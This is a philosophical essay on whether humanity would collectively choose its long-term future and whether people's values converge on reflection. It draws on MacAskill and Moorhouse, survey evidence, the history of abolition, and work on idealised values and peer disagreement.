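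A procedure that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. In an interview reproduced by MichaelA, MacAskill considers giving each of ten billion people a ten-billionth of the universe and letting them trade. He thinks this would turn out pretty well, but worries that if there is a correct moral view, many people might miss it, and then a different process might be better. Giving everyone a share is a good way to conciliate people who will never agree, but it does much less to help them find out who is right, because people with their own share don't have to convince anyone else.

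### Outcomes that nobody chose

Many of the largest changes in history happened without any procedure for choosing them. Farming is the main example in Assadi's paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been able to choose.

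Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves everyone a little disappointed doesn't count, because the parties would have accepted it in a bargain. Such a future isn't bad by definition, but the practices that win are those that help people or machines compete, and people valued friendship and music for other reasons.

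This gives the decider a reason for distrust that doesn't depend on whether people share her values. Suppose a thousand colonies begin with exactly her values. They spend part of their resources on living well and the rest on founding new colonies, and their number doubles every 20,000 years. Then one colony's values drift slightly and it starts spending everything on expansion, so that it and its descendants double every 10,000 years. After 200,000 years, the drifted colony has about a million descendants, and so do the other 999 put together. From then on the expanders outnumber the rest, without anyone having voted for this or anyone in the other colonies having changed their mind.

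Fear could have a similar effect even without drift. Even if all groups share the same values and would prefer to leave the galaxies alone for a while, no group can check the others' values. Each may fear that a group with different values will take the galaxies first, so they may all launch at once.

Christiano expected competition to do less damage, because people with almost any goal will compete first and pursue their goal later. That is a good answer if the competition ends while they still have their goal. Assadi worries that it may go on for so long that the only ones left have given up every goal except competing. In an extreme case from Bostrom, digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete economically.

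Assadi describes three ways people might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that help people compete but that nobody wants. States could coordinate without one, much as fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that people could safely ignore their rivals.

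Assadi uses these conditions to put a lower limit on the risk. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that no suitable world government appears, a 50 per cent chance that states then fail to coordinate, and a 50 per cent chance that defence is also too weak. If competition is bound to win when all three fail, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

These numbers are invented, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. They illustrate that anyone who dismisses the risk must be very confident that at least one of the three will happen. If star systems are easy to defend, as MacAskill believes, one of the three would happen, but only once people own the systems, not during the rush to claim them.

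There is also evidence that people can resist competition. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks probably holds back their economies, and some constitutions and religions have shaped events for centuries. Assadi suspects this ability to resist depends partly on modern wealth, which may not last if populations grow until most people struggle to survive. But AI systems that kept their goals indefinitely could stop a society's values from drifting.

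A more sweeping view is that impersonal forces determine the whole course of history. Sandberg replies that small events can have enormous effects, as when the people at one meeting in 1944 designed the Bretton Woods system, which created the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody ever chooses, but it gives less support to the hope that humanity as a whole chooses, because very few people were at the meeting.

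Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, expects most future suffering to come from developments that unexpectedly become irreversible, rather than from plans people carry out after years of careful thought. If he is right, the decider could spend her whole year finding out what people value and still miss the greatest danger.

### What "humanity would choose" can mean

The claim that humanity would choose to settle the galaxies is incomplete until someone specifies who takes part, which options they have, whether they report wants or judgements, whether they reflect beforehand and what rule combines their answers. It is then an ordinary prediction about what that procedure would produce. Coherent extrapolated volition also needs a rule for combining people's extrapolated wishes, just as an election needs a rule for counting votes. Bargaining needs a rule for what happens if the talks fail.

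If an option beats every other by a large majority, wins on points, and has the highest total under any reasonable set of weights, it is harmless to say that humanity would choose it. Avoiding extinction probably meets all three conditions. When different procedures produce different results, humanity has no further opinion that could settle which is right.

So the value share of letting humanity choose depends on the procedure used. Suppose the decider values settling at 100, waiting at 40 and staying at 5. With the three blocs whose majority preferences form a cycle, deferring to humanity has a value share of 1, 0.4 or 0.05, depending on which option is voted on last, even though the voters and their values stay the same. The decider can't tell which of these she will get if she knows only that people are wise and kind.

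She also has to consider who will take part in a long reflection. *Reading List Preview* raises the worry that they will be people who already like reflecting, and that they may lose sympathy with anyone who disagrees. Ord compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, but most people alive at the time took no part in it, and nobody asked them whether they wanted it.

Ord's own book contains an example of how much a rule can matter. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59. The crew had been out of radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. As Ord tells it, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. But the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board, so the launch also needed his consent, and he refused. On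 any of the other three submarines, two men's consent would have been enough.

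## Whether people's values converge when they reflect

If everyone came to want the same thing after enough thought, it would hardly matter which voting rule humanity used. The expansionists, homebodies and deliberators would all rank the same option first, and nobody could change the result by choosing what people voted on last. The decider could give the galaxies to a parliament, a committee or a king and expect the same outcome, as long as whoever received them took the time to reflect.

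### The strong claim

The strong claim is that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would converge in the stricter sense of both finding out what makes the future good and wanting to pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this *widespread, accurate and motivational convergence*. Suppose the monk, the rancher and the economist each speak for a third of humanity. If only the monk finds the right view, convergence isn't widespread. If all three agree to fill the galaxies with slaves, it isn't accurate. If they agree that a galaxy of blissful minds would be best, but each builds a palace there instead, it isn't motivational.

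The strong claim also requires people to be motivated to do whatever is best, which philosophers call wanting to promote the good *de dicto*. Suppose Beth has this motivation and helps the poor because she believes that doing so is best. She would switch if she learned that something else did more good. Alice helps the poor because she cares about them, and she would carry on even if she learned the same thing. She wants to promote the good only *de re*, and people like her may never act on a surprising moral discovery.

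MacAskill and Moorhouse use "reasonably good conditions" to mean that nothing, such as an early lock-in, prevents people who want a great future from creating one. If the strong claim is true, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a great future. MacAskill writes in a summary for the EA Forum that a surprising number of people he has talked to, including some antirealists, hold something like this view.

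MacAskill doesn't count agreement alone as convergence. In a written debate on the EA Forum in March 2025 (Tremlett, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked him how convergence could be unlikely if lock-in was likely, since a regime that locked in its values might make everyone agree. MacAskill answered that by convergence he meant people having the correct moral views on everything that matters significantly, and acting on them. A dictator who silenced all her critics might produce complete agreement without meeting this definition.

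### If there are moral truths

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the strong claim mainly by considering moral realism and antirealism in turn. They think convergence is more likely if realism is true, because people would have something to discover. But a truth that doesn't depend on what anyone values could be very far from what anyone wants. They expect most people would find it weird or even alien.

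Whether people would act on such a truth depends on how moral beliefs motivate them. *Internalists* think that if you believe an act is wrong, you must have at least some motivation to avoid it, while *externalists* think you can believe it's wrong and not care. Suppose the truth is that the rancher should give up his galaxy so that somebody can fill it with tiny, ecstatic minds. If internalism is right, he may refuse to hear the argument, because believing it would make him want to give up the galaxy. If externalism is right, he can listen, agree and keep the galaxy anyway. Some people already avoid lectures on how much they should give to charity, while others accept that they should give more and don't.

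The internalist half of this argument is weaker, because a whole society would find it harder to avoid an argument for centuries than one rancher would for a lifetime. The rancher's children might also hear the argument before they had galaxies of their own to lose. Externalism is a bigger problem for the strong claim, because better arguments won't help if people agree with them and do nothing. Both halves also rely on a guess that the truth would seem alien.

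The philosopher Michael Smith's account of moral truth rules out a truth that would leave fully rational people indifferent. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned early draft of a similar argument by cases, reports Smith's view that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. Smith was also fairly confident that they would converge. But the people voting on the galaxies aren't fully rational, and if fully rational people would still want different things, Smith's account implies that there is no such truth for the voters to find.

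Other realists don't make truth depend on agreement. Sarah McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism Without Convergence*, denies that realists must expect rational and informed people to agree. Suppose a man starts out certain that only his own clan matters, and adjusts his other beliefs until they all fit. He might make no mistake in his reasoning and still be wrong, because he started from a false belief. If McGrath is right, permanent disagreement wouldn't refute realism. But there could then be a right answer about how best to use the galaxies that most people never accept, which is bad news for a decider who hopes that humanity will find it.

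### If there are none

In discussing antirealism, MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on subjectivism. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences, which is very unlikely, if only because most people put themselves first.

Subjectivists who appeal to idealised preferences can allow for convergence, if everyone's idealised self would want the same things. But if one correct way of idealising applied to everybody, subjectivists would have to accept the kind of objective standard they set out to avoid. And if each person reflects in whatever way they prefer, it is hard to see why they should all come to want the same things.

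Even people who agree on a great deal would have many questions to settle before their values converged. If the hedonists Ana and Ben agreed on whether serenity or elation is better, they would still have to agree on which sizes and types of brain produce the better state most efficiently. People who also value knowledge or beauty would have to agree on how to weigh these against happiness, and on how quickly more of a good thing stops adding value. People might also reflect differently, because one trusts simple theories while another trusts intuitions, or because one is willing to accept conclusions much further from their initial views.

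Suppose there are twenty such questions, and two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each. If the questions are independent, the chance that they agree on all twenty is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If two people reflect on twenty independent questions about value and have an even chance of agreeing on each, the chance that they agree on all twenty is about one in a million. In practice the questions aren't independent, since someone who likes simple theories will tend to give the simple answer every time, so full agreement is more likely than this. How much a few remaining differences would matter depends on how fragile value is, meaning how much is lost when values are slightly wrong.

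Human nature gives people some common starting points, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think that relying on it to produce exact agreement is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The early draft adds that our final preferences will depend heavily on monkeys, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, having developed higher intelligence. Sharon Street similarly argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection has deeply influenced what we value, and that we would value different things if we had evolved to live more like lions. She has also imagined a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants above all to torture people and would still want to after correcting every factual mistake. On her view, he makes no error. Such people may be very rare, but better reasoning alone wouldn't change them.

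According to the same draft, the philosopher David Sobel accepts that people's idealised preferences determine what is valuable for them, but denies that convergence is likely. So a subjectivist about value need not expect everyone's values to converge.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They think it more likely that either hardly anyone would converge or something about the world would lead very different minds to the same values. For example, pleasure might feel good in a way that leads anyone who experiences it to believe it is good. The draft's writer likes this idea, but admits to being "almost certainly wrong" about metaethics. Even people who agreed might miss the best experiences if they didn't explore widely enough. If some unusual state of matter could produce experiences a hundred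 times better than any other, a civilisation that never tried it would lose almost all possible value, even if its members agreed perfectly about everything they had tried.

### What people agree on today

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things help with almost any goal, so the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of them. For example, people who work together to cure diseases may disagree once they can design minds.

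People also have practical reasons to agree with those around them. Polygamy was once a defining practice of the Mormon Church, and the United States government pressed the Church hard to end it. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation that the Church should prohibit the practice. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, so pressure to change what people do can eventually change what they believe.

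Another reason for doubt is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by 10 degrees will be less than two metres apart after 10 metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

Derek Parfit used a more hopeful comparison in *On What Matters* (2011). He compared the best versions of three rival moral theories to climbers on different sides of the same mountain, who can start far apart and meet at the top. He also claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. But neither the mountain nor the open plain helps settle whether values converge, because each comparison has an answer built in. Parfit's "similar" beliefs might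 also not be similar enough, if small differences lead to much worse outcomes.

Advanced AI could allow far more reflection than anyone has managed so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points and in different ways. This should remove many disagreements that come from factual mistakes or bad reasoning. But people might use AI the way politicians usually use advisers, choosing ones who share their outlook and asking how to pursue it rather than whether it is wrong. Even an open-minded person might not follow an argument that her simulated self took a million years to develop. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

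### The 2025 debate

In Tremlett's symposium, a participant called OscarD questioned MacAskill's scepticism. OscarD argued that people defend factory farming partly because ending it would be costly. Once almost nobody eats animals, OscarD thought, people will have no need to defend the practice, and their beliefs about animals will probably change. OscarD also expected global culture to become more uniform, and people to drop disagreements based on mistakes as they become better informed.

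OscarD's most ambitious suggestion was that very rational people might treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence, survey everyone's views each year and defer heavily to the result. They could then agree on what to do even while their intuitions still differed. But this works only if people report their own intuitions in the survey, rather than the views they adopted by deferring. If 60 per cent lean towards settling the galaxies and everyone then adopts and reports the majority view, the next survey will show complete agreement even though nobody has heard a new argument.

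Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and antirealist, expected more limited agreement. He thought people would come to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when that takes few enough resources, but might still disagree about population ethics, the value of nature and which beings are conscious. This would fall far short of the strong claim, but it could still make the decider's vote much safer, because people who disagreed about the best use of a galaxy might at least agree not to use it in ways that cause unnecessary suffering.

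Tyler John, an AI researcher, was much more pessimistic than MacAskill. MacAskill asked him how likely people in general were to converge on what is right, and John gave this rough calculation:

10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁶

The first term is the chance that people would happen to share his exact tastes. The rest starts from a 1 in 10,000 chance that there is a kind of moral or religious truth he doesn't understand. He multiplied this by the chances that humanity's starting conditions would lead people to it, that they would reach it before other values became locked in, and that it would motivate them strongly. The result is about two in a million, and it is that low almost entirely because of the 1 in 10,000 figure. If that figure were 1 in 10, the result would be 0.0024, a thousand times higher.

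MacAskill also asked whether a significant minority might come to agree with John, and John admitted that he should be more humble. He supposed a 1 in 30 chance that hedonists who care about consequences and know the facts would all want much the same thing, and that 1 in 20 powerful people would become hedonists of this kind. On these numbers, his allies would have an expected 1/600 of all resources. John said he was making the numbers up, but this is a large concession from someone who had started by saying that perhaps nobody else shared his exact values.

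Tremlett, who hosted the debate, worried that agreement might make things worse. Religions that demand exclusive loyalty and try to convert everyone may spread further than tolerant ones, and moral outlooks with the same traits might too. A world that came to agree could then have settled on something extreme and closed. OscarD, one of the optimists, shared the sceptics' view that nobody should rely on convergence. Answering questions in a later *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse said that trusting future people to converge on what is ultimately valuable is less tenable than it first appears, but "not totally doomed".

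### Surveys of values

Most of the survey evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about family, religion, politics and morality since 1981. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite its finding that as societies industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy, they tend to become more secular and to value self-expression more. This trend may not be convergence on liberal values, because countries can all shift in the same direction while growing further apart.

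Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took 40 questions that appeared in every round of the survey, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured how widely the countries' averages spread. The spread grew on 27 of them. It grew most on questions about tolerance, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable, where it increased by 141 per cent. It grew by 61 per cent for euthanasia and by 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

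Some countries' values moved in opposite directions. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Others moved in the same direction at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Income per person roughly doubled in both places, so getting richer didn't make their values converge.

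The overall divergence is small. A country's average distance from the global midpoint grew by about 0.003 with each of the survey's seven rounds, or roughly 0.02 in total on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence has also slowed. In 33 countries with data for all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. The values of neighbouring countries, though, became more alike.

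Jackson and Medvedev conclude that globalisation and contact between groups are not enough to make values converge. This counts against OscarD's prediction about global culture, at least for the past forty years. It is much weaker evidence about whether values converge on reflection, because people answering a survey usually haven't thought long about the questions. The 40 questions also leave out many values, and none covers how people would use a galaxy.

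Professional philosophers have at least thought about ethics for longer. David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 of them to take the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, and 1,785 responded. About 37 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, which emphasises good character, 32 per cent towards deontology, which emphasises duties, and 31 per cent towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. If each philosopher belonged to just one of three camps of these sizes, two picked at random would agree with probability

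0.37² + 0.32² + 0.31² ≈ 0.34

That is almost exactly the result three equal groups would give. About 62 per cent also leaned towards moral realism, so even many people who believe there is a truth about ethics disagree about what it is.

The philosophers agreed much more about some particular cases. For instance, 77 per cent would refuse to enter an experience machine and 13 per cent would accept. Optimists about convergence could also argue that philosophers have a professional reason to disagree, since it is hard to build a career on agreeing with others. But people who choose a galaxy's future will face cases where moral theories give different answers, and philosophers still have no common theory for those cases after decades of study.

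### When people deliberate together

Deliberative polls give ordinary people time to think. The organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In one such poll, America in One Room, more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend near Dallas in September 2019 discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same questions but did not attend the event.

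James Fishkin and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that after deliberating, Republicans and Democrats moved closer on most of the issues where they had been furthest apart. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from nearly 80 per cent to about 40. Democrats became less enthusiastic about some of their own expensive proposals. For example, their support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60 per cent to about 20.

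This is the best evidence here for the optimists. But the participants were discussing policies, and people may stop supporting a policy because they learn what it costs, without changing their minds about what ultimately matters. They were also face to face with people they had just met, and probably wanted to get on with them.

Groups can converge for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, describes an experiment from the 1930s in which Muzafer Sherif showed people a stationary spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. At first they saw very different movements, but their judgements grew closer when they had to describe what they saw to the group. Since the light hadn't moved, they couldn't have been converging on the distance it had really travelled.

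The strong claim is about far longer reflection than four days of discussion or even a philosopher's forty-year career. Everyone in these studies also had to live among people who might dislike their conclusions. So we can't tell from these findings what people would value after centuries of thought free of social pressure. That pressure could make people's values look more alike than they are, and lack of time could hide an agreement they would eventually reach.

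### Past moral progress

Smith argues that people once disagreed as stubbornly about slavery as they do about other questions now, and that moral argument helped end such disagreements. He thinks the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths that were far from obvious. According to Hassan, Michael Huemer finds the same trend in attitudes to war, torture, women's suffrage and much else, and says it has lasted for millennia and sped up in the past two centuries. Peter Singer asks whether it can be an accident that moral concern has widened from people's own group towards everyone.

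One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies is that modern people got their values from the same history they are judging, so they would be likely to approve of the direction it took. If a society's values wandered at random along a line, from 0 to 3 to 5 to 7 over three centuries, someone living at 7 would see each century as an improvement on the last. But not all the evidence for progress comes from hindsight. Enslaved people objected to slavery at the time without needing modern values.

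Even genuine progress might not continue. The spread of liberal values could have been a single historical accident, and other values might easily have spread instead if China had industrialised first or Germany had won the Second World War. Societies that give people freedom and education may do better in an industrial economy, but that advantage could disappear once AI makes human labour worthless. Or countries may have adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. If any of these explanations is right, we shouldn't expect the trend to continue until people reach the best future.

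Whether a change counts as progress can also depend on who is judging. A total utilitarian might regret that families have become so small. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have over a billion people, most of them enjoying life in a rich democracy. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these examples are disputable, but anyone who considers these changes losses can't see the past century as steady improvement.

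Much past progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens and people who never come to exist can't do this, and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude wouldn't want to. In choosing what to do with their galaxies, the decider will face many questions about such beings, so the method that worked best in the past may not be available.

Hassan adds that moral argument supports realism only if people changed their minds because they heard sound arguments and recognised them as sound. But people also give in to skilful speakers, or even attractive ones. In one study, young Chinese men were more likely to accept an unfair offer when it came from an attractive woman. Sobel's more serious complaint is that moral arguments have often been "addressed to those poorly positioned to object". When one people conquers another and runs its schools,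 agreement between them a century later is weak evidence of who was right.

### Was the abolition of slavery an accident?

Huemer explains abolition by saying that slavery was unjust. If that were enough, other societies should have eventually abolished it even without the British campaign. But slavery had been unjust for thousands of years before the campaign, so something else must explain why the campaign succeeded when it did.

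Some historians point to economic changes that made abolition likely. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery had helped to pay for British industry, and that Britain turned against it once the Caribbean plantations had become less useful. In *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility* (1985), Thomas Haskell instead thought that people had learned through markets to keep promises and consider the distant effects of their actions, and so came to feel responsible for suffering far away. Abolition looks less like an accident on both accounts, but only Haskell's gives people's moral outlook much of a role. On Williams's account, slavery might have continued if the economy had been different.

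Seymour Drescher disputed Williams's economics in *Econocide* (1977), arguing that the slave system was still valuable and growing when Britain banned the slave trade in 1807. If he is right, the campaigners won against their country's economic interests. That would support the hope that moral conviction can motivate people, though it wouldn't show that the campaign was bound to happen.

In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before anyone organised an effective movement against it. He argues that the American Revolution changed this, because the quarrel with the colonies made slavery a test of which side really cared about liberty. Without that war, the slaveholders of the Caribbean and North America might have stayed together in one empire and been much harder to defeat.

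Brown's account fits the strong claim badly, since it suggests that widespread disapproval can last a long time without much effect. It is also hard to check, because we can't observe what would have happened without the American Revolution. The number of countries that have since abolished slavery is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of them did so under British pressure, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note. Abolitions that result from one country's pressure aren't independent, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to many.

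Abolition also didn't mean that everyone had come to accept one moral view. When Parliament ended slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. In the 1940s, long after Europe had condemned slavery, Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work for it. The history of abolition shows that large moral changes are possible and, if Drescher is right, that people will sometimes make sacrifices for them, but it doesn't show that reflection would have led every society to the same values.

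### Evidence that would favour one side

A better test would keep people apart. Suppose five groups with very different starting values, and with AI advisers trained in different ways, reflect for decades without contact. Each writes down what it would do with a distant galaxy, choosing from ten plans, before it learns what the others have chosen. If they were picking at random, the chance that all five would choose the same plan would be

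(1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

Agreement between the groups would therefore be strong evidence of a common cause, though that cause might be a bias they all shared. The evidence would be stronger if their views grew closer the longer they reflected, and stronger still if aliens or AI systems with very different origins reached the same conclusion.

The sceptics would gain support if the groups corrected their factual mistakes, understood one another's arguments and still moved further apart. A lasting split between two groups that had both reasoned carefully would count especially against Smith and Parfit, and less against McGrath, who could say that one of the groups was wrong.

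Agreement between whole civilisations would need more careful interpretation. The early draft warns that they might all end up wanting whatever brings economic power, technology or a large population. So it would help to look for agreement on things that give no competitive advantage, such as sparing animals that nobody needs to fear.

Finally, the test would have to give people something to lose. If a group concluded that its galaxy should go to somebody else, the decider could offer to arrange the transfer. If most groups accepted, she would have some evidence that reflection changes what people do as well as what they say. If they agreed with the argument but kept the galaxy, MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry about externalism would look well founded.

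## Whether one person's reflection is a reliable standard

Groups that reflected separately for decades might still want different things for the same galaxy. One person could also reach different values if she were able to reflect twice from the same starting point, reading the same books in a different order. The decider has judged every plan so far by her reflective values, so she needs to know whether she has only one set of them.

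### One person, many ideal selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you would value. The view is appealing partly because it explains how you can be wrong about your own values. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot that feels nothing, and if he knew this he would stop caring. Harriet's case is less simple, because she wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. Idealisation is supposed to remove the cruel desire, but Carlsmith asks why the wish should take priority, since both are just desires.

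Idealisation is supposed to turn a person's desires, habits and principles into a coherent set of values, but these are so tangled together at the start that nobody can check the result against an original. A machine that maximises paperclips, by contrast, might have its goal written in one place in its code, so a programmer could make it cleverer and check that the goal was still there.

Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of light bouncing between tiny machines that compute something no human could understand. Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness, though he thinks it probably isn't conscious, and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has turned into an alien.

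To decide whether to trust her ideal self, the decider needs to know which ways of reflecting are good ones. She might rely on full information alone, since the facts don't depend on her values. But the order in which she learns the facts may affect her conclusions, and knowing them won't settle how to weigh a simple theory against a strong intuition. She might use whatever method she favours now, but she may be torn between several, and some people favour methods that would lock in their mistakes early. Or she might use the method that her ideal self would choose. That is circular, and nearly any process could pass the test, since even someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

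Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad reasoning but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If the decider reads it, she will want the galaxies for herself and be glad she read it, though if she doesn't, she may go on thinking of it as a kind of brainwashing. She has to use the values she already has to decide whether the novel belongs in her reflection.

Her value shares also become less definite. Suppose a vote would leave most of the galaxies wild. One version of her reflective self might value this outcome at 0.9, while another, who had read different books, might value it at 0.1. These values differ by a factor of 9, which is close to Christiano's factor of 10.

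Carlsmith still thinks reflection is useful. Hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so he can safely call that goal a mistake. Most of them might also create a better world than he would create today. But where they disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to listen to, and that he partly creates his values by choosing, instead of discovering them.

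A reader of his essay says that people with firm convictions have something to lose if they defer to a process they barely understand. Another reader suggests going in small steps, with each slightly wiser self approving the next. That would help with obvious problems, such as deciding while frightened or short of sleep. But a long series of steps that each seemed sensible at the time might still lead to galaxy Joe.

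### Deferring to a later self

People often defer to a better-informed later self without any difficulty. If you know that tomorrow, after studying the weather charts, you will think there is a 25 per cent chance of rain at the weekend, you should think so today. The *reflection principle* extends this to every claim. In the notation of Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, it is

P(H | I will have P′) = P′(H)

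Here P stands for your present probabilities, P′ for your later ones, and H for any claim. If you suppose that you will later give H a certain probability, you should give it that probability now.

The principle needs exceptions. Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and certain that he can drive, but he shouldn't believe now that he will be fit to drive. Joe had sushi this morning and will have forgotten it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it today. Elga deals with forgetting by amending the principle so that you should believe what your later self would believe if they also knew everything you know now. This doesn't help Bob, because drink will impair his judgement. Elga thinks it is rarely sensible to defer completely to anyone. If a forecaster you trusted predicted that it would rain aubergines, for example, you would doubt her sanity instead of believing her.

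A later self may be better informed or may have impaired judgement, and it is much harder to tell which with values than with factual beliefs. Someone who changes her mind about whether it will rain at the weekend has usually seen some evidence, and she can later check whether she was right. If the decider cares about forests now but her later self doesn't, she may have learned something important, or she may just have spent a century among people who build cities. If there are moral truths, she should defer to her later self as far as reflection is likely to bring her closer to them. If there are none, learning that she will stop caring about forests doesn't by itself give her a reason to care less about them now.

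Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, asks which values a person should use when their values change. In one example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. In another, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

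Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves much like the members of a group, and to take a weighted average of their values. Suppose the decider now values a plan for cities at 80 and a plan for forests at 40, but expects to value them at 30 and 90 after a century of reflection. If her present self has weight *w* and her later self has the rest, the two plans are worth

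cities: 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*)

forests: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

Cities win only if *w* is more than 0.6.

The decider still has to choose *w*. She must also assume that a unit means the same to both selves, which raises the old problem of comparing one person's gains with another's. Like Cheragh, she may also affect which later self she becomes by what she decides now. Although her later selves can't outvote her, she therefore faces some of the same difficulties as a divided humanity.

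### When almost everyone disagrees

Other people may notice mistakes that none of the decider's later selves would find. Suppose she favours cities after her year of reflection, then learns that most of humanity would leave the galaxies wild. Philosophers disagree about how much this should change her view.

Elga defends the *equal weight view*. Suppose two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch the same finish. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other becomes equally confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks each should now give themselves only an even chance of being right. If you were instead 70 per cent confident in your own verdict every time you and your friend disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would be almost certain that your friend had made more of the mistakes. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion without ever being told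 who won a race.

A case from the philosopher David Christensen seems to be a counterexample to the equal weight view. You and a friend work out what each person owes on a restaurant bill, and you get $28 while she gets $280. You don't have to treat the two answers as equally likely. Elga agrees, but thinks the equal weight view gives the same verdict, because before doing the sum you would have said that if your friend's answer struck you as insane, she had probably made the mistake. On this view, you should rely on your earlier opinion of each person's reliability, adjusted for the circumstances of the disagreement, but not on your reasoning about the disputed question itself.

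Elga and Christensen are *conciliatory*, meaning they think you should move your view towards the views of people you consider as reliable as yourself. Thomas Kelly is more *steadfast*. He argues that when two people have the same evidence and only one has judged it correctly, that person can reasonably keep her view and the other should change. This fits the idea that a good argument stays good when a clever person misunderstands it. But it gives the decider little practical help, because she might feel just as sure if she were the one who had misunderstood.

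The equal weight view might force anyone with intelligent friends to suspend judgement on nearly every controversial question. Elga denies this, pointing out that you can consider someone your equal at arithmetic but not on euthanasia. The decider could abuse this distinction by declaring that anybody who disagrees with her about ethics must be bad at it. She would need a reason other than the disagreement itself to doubt their judgement, such as a record of careless factual mistakes.

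She has one good reason to think most voters are less reliable than she is, since they have had an evening to think and she has had a year. But she can use Elga's treatment of forgetful selves and ask what the voters would think if they knew what she has learned. If a thousand people, picked at random, studied the question for the same year and nine hundred of them still wanted the galaxies left wild, she could no longer attribute the disagreement to her extra study.

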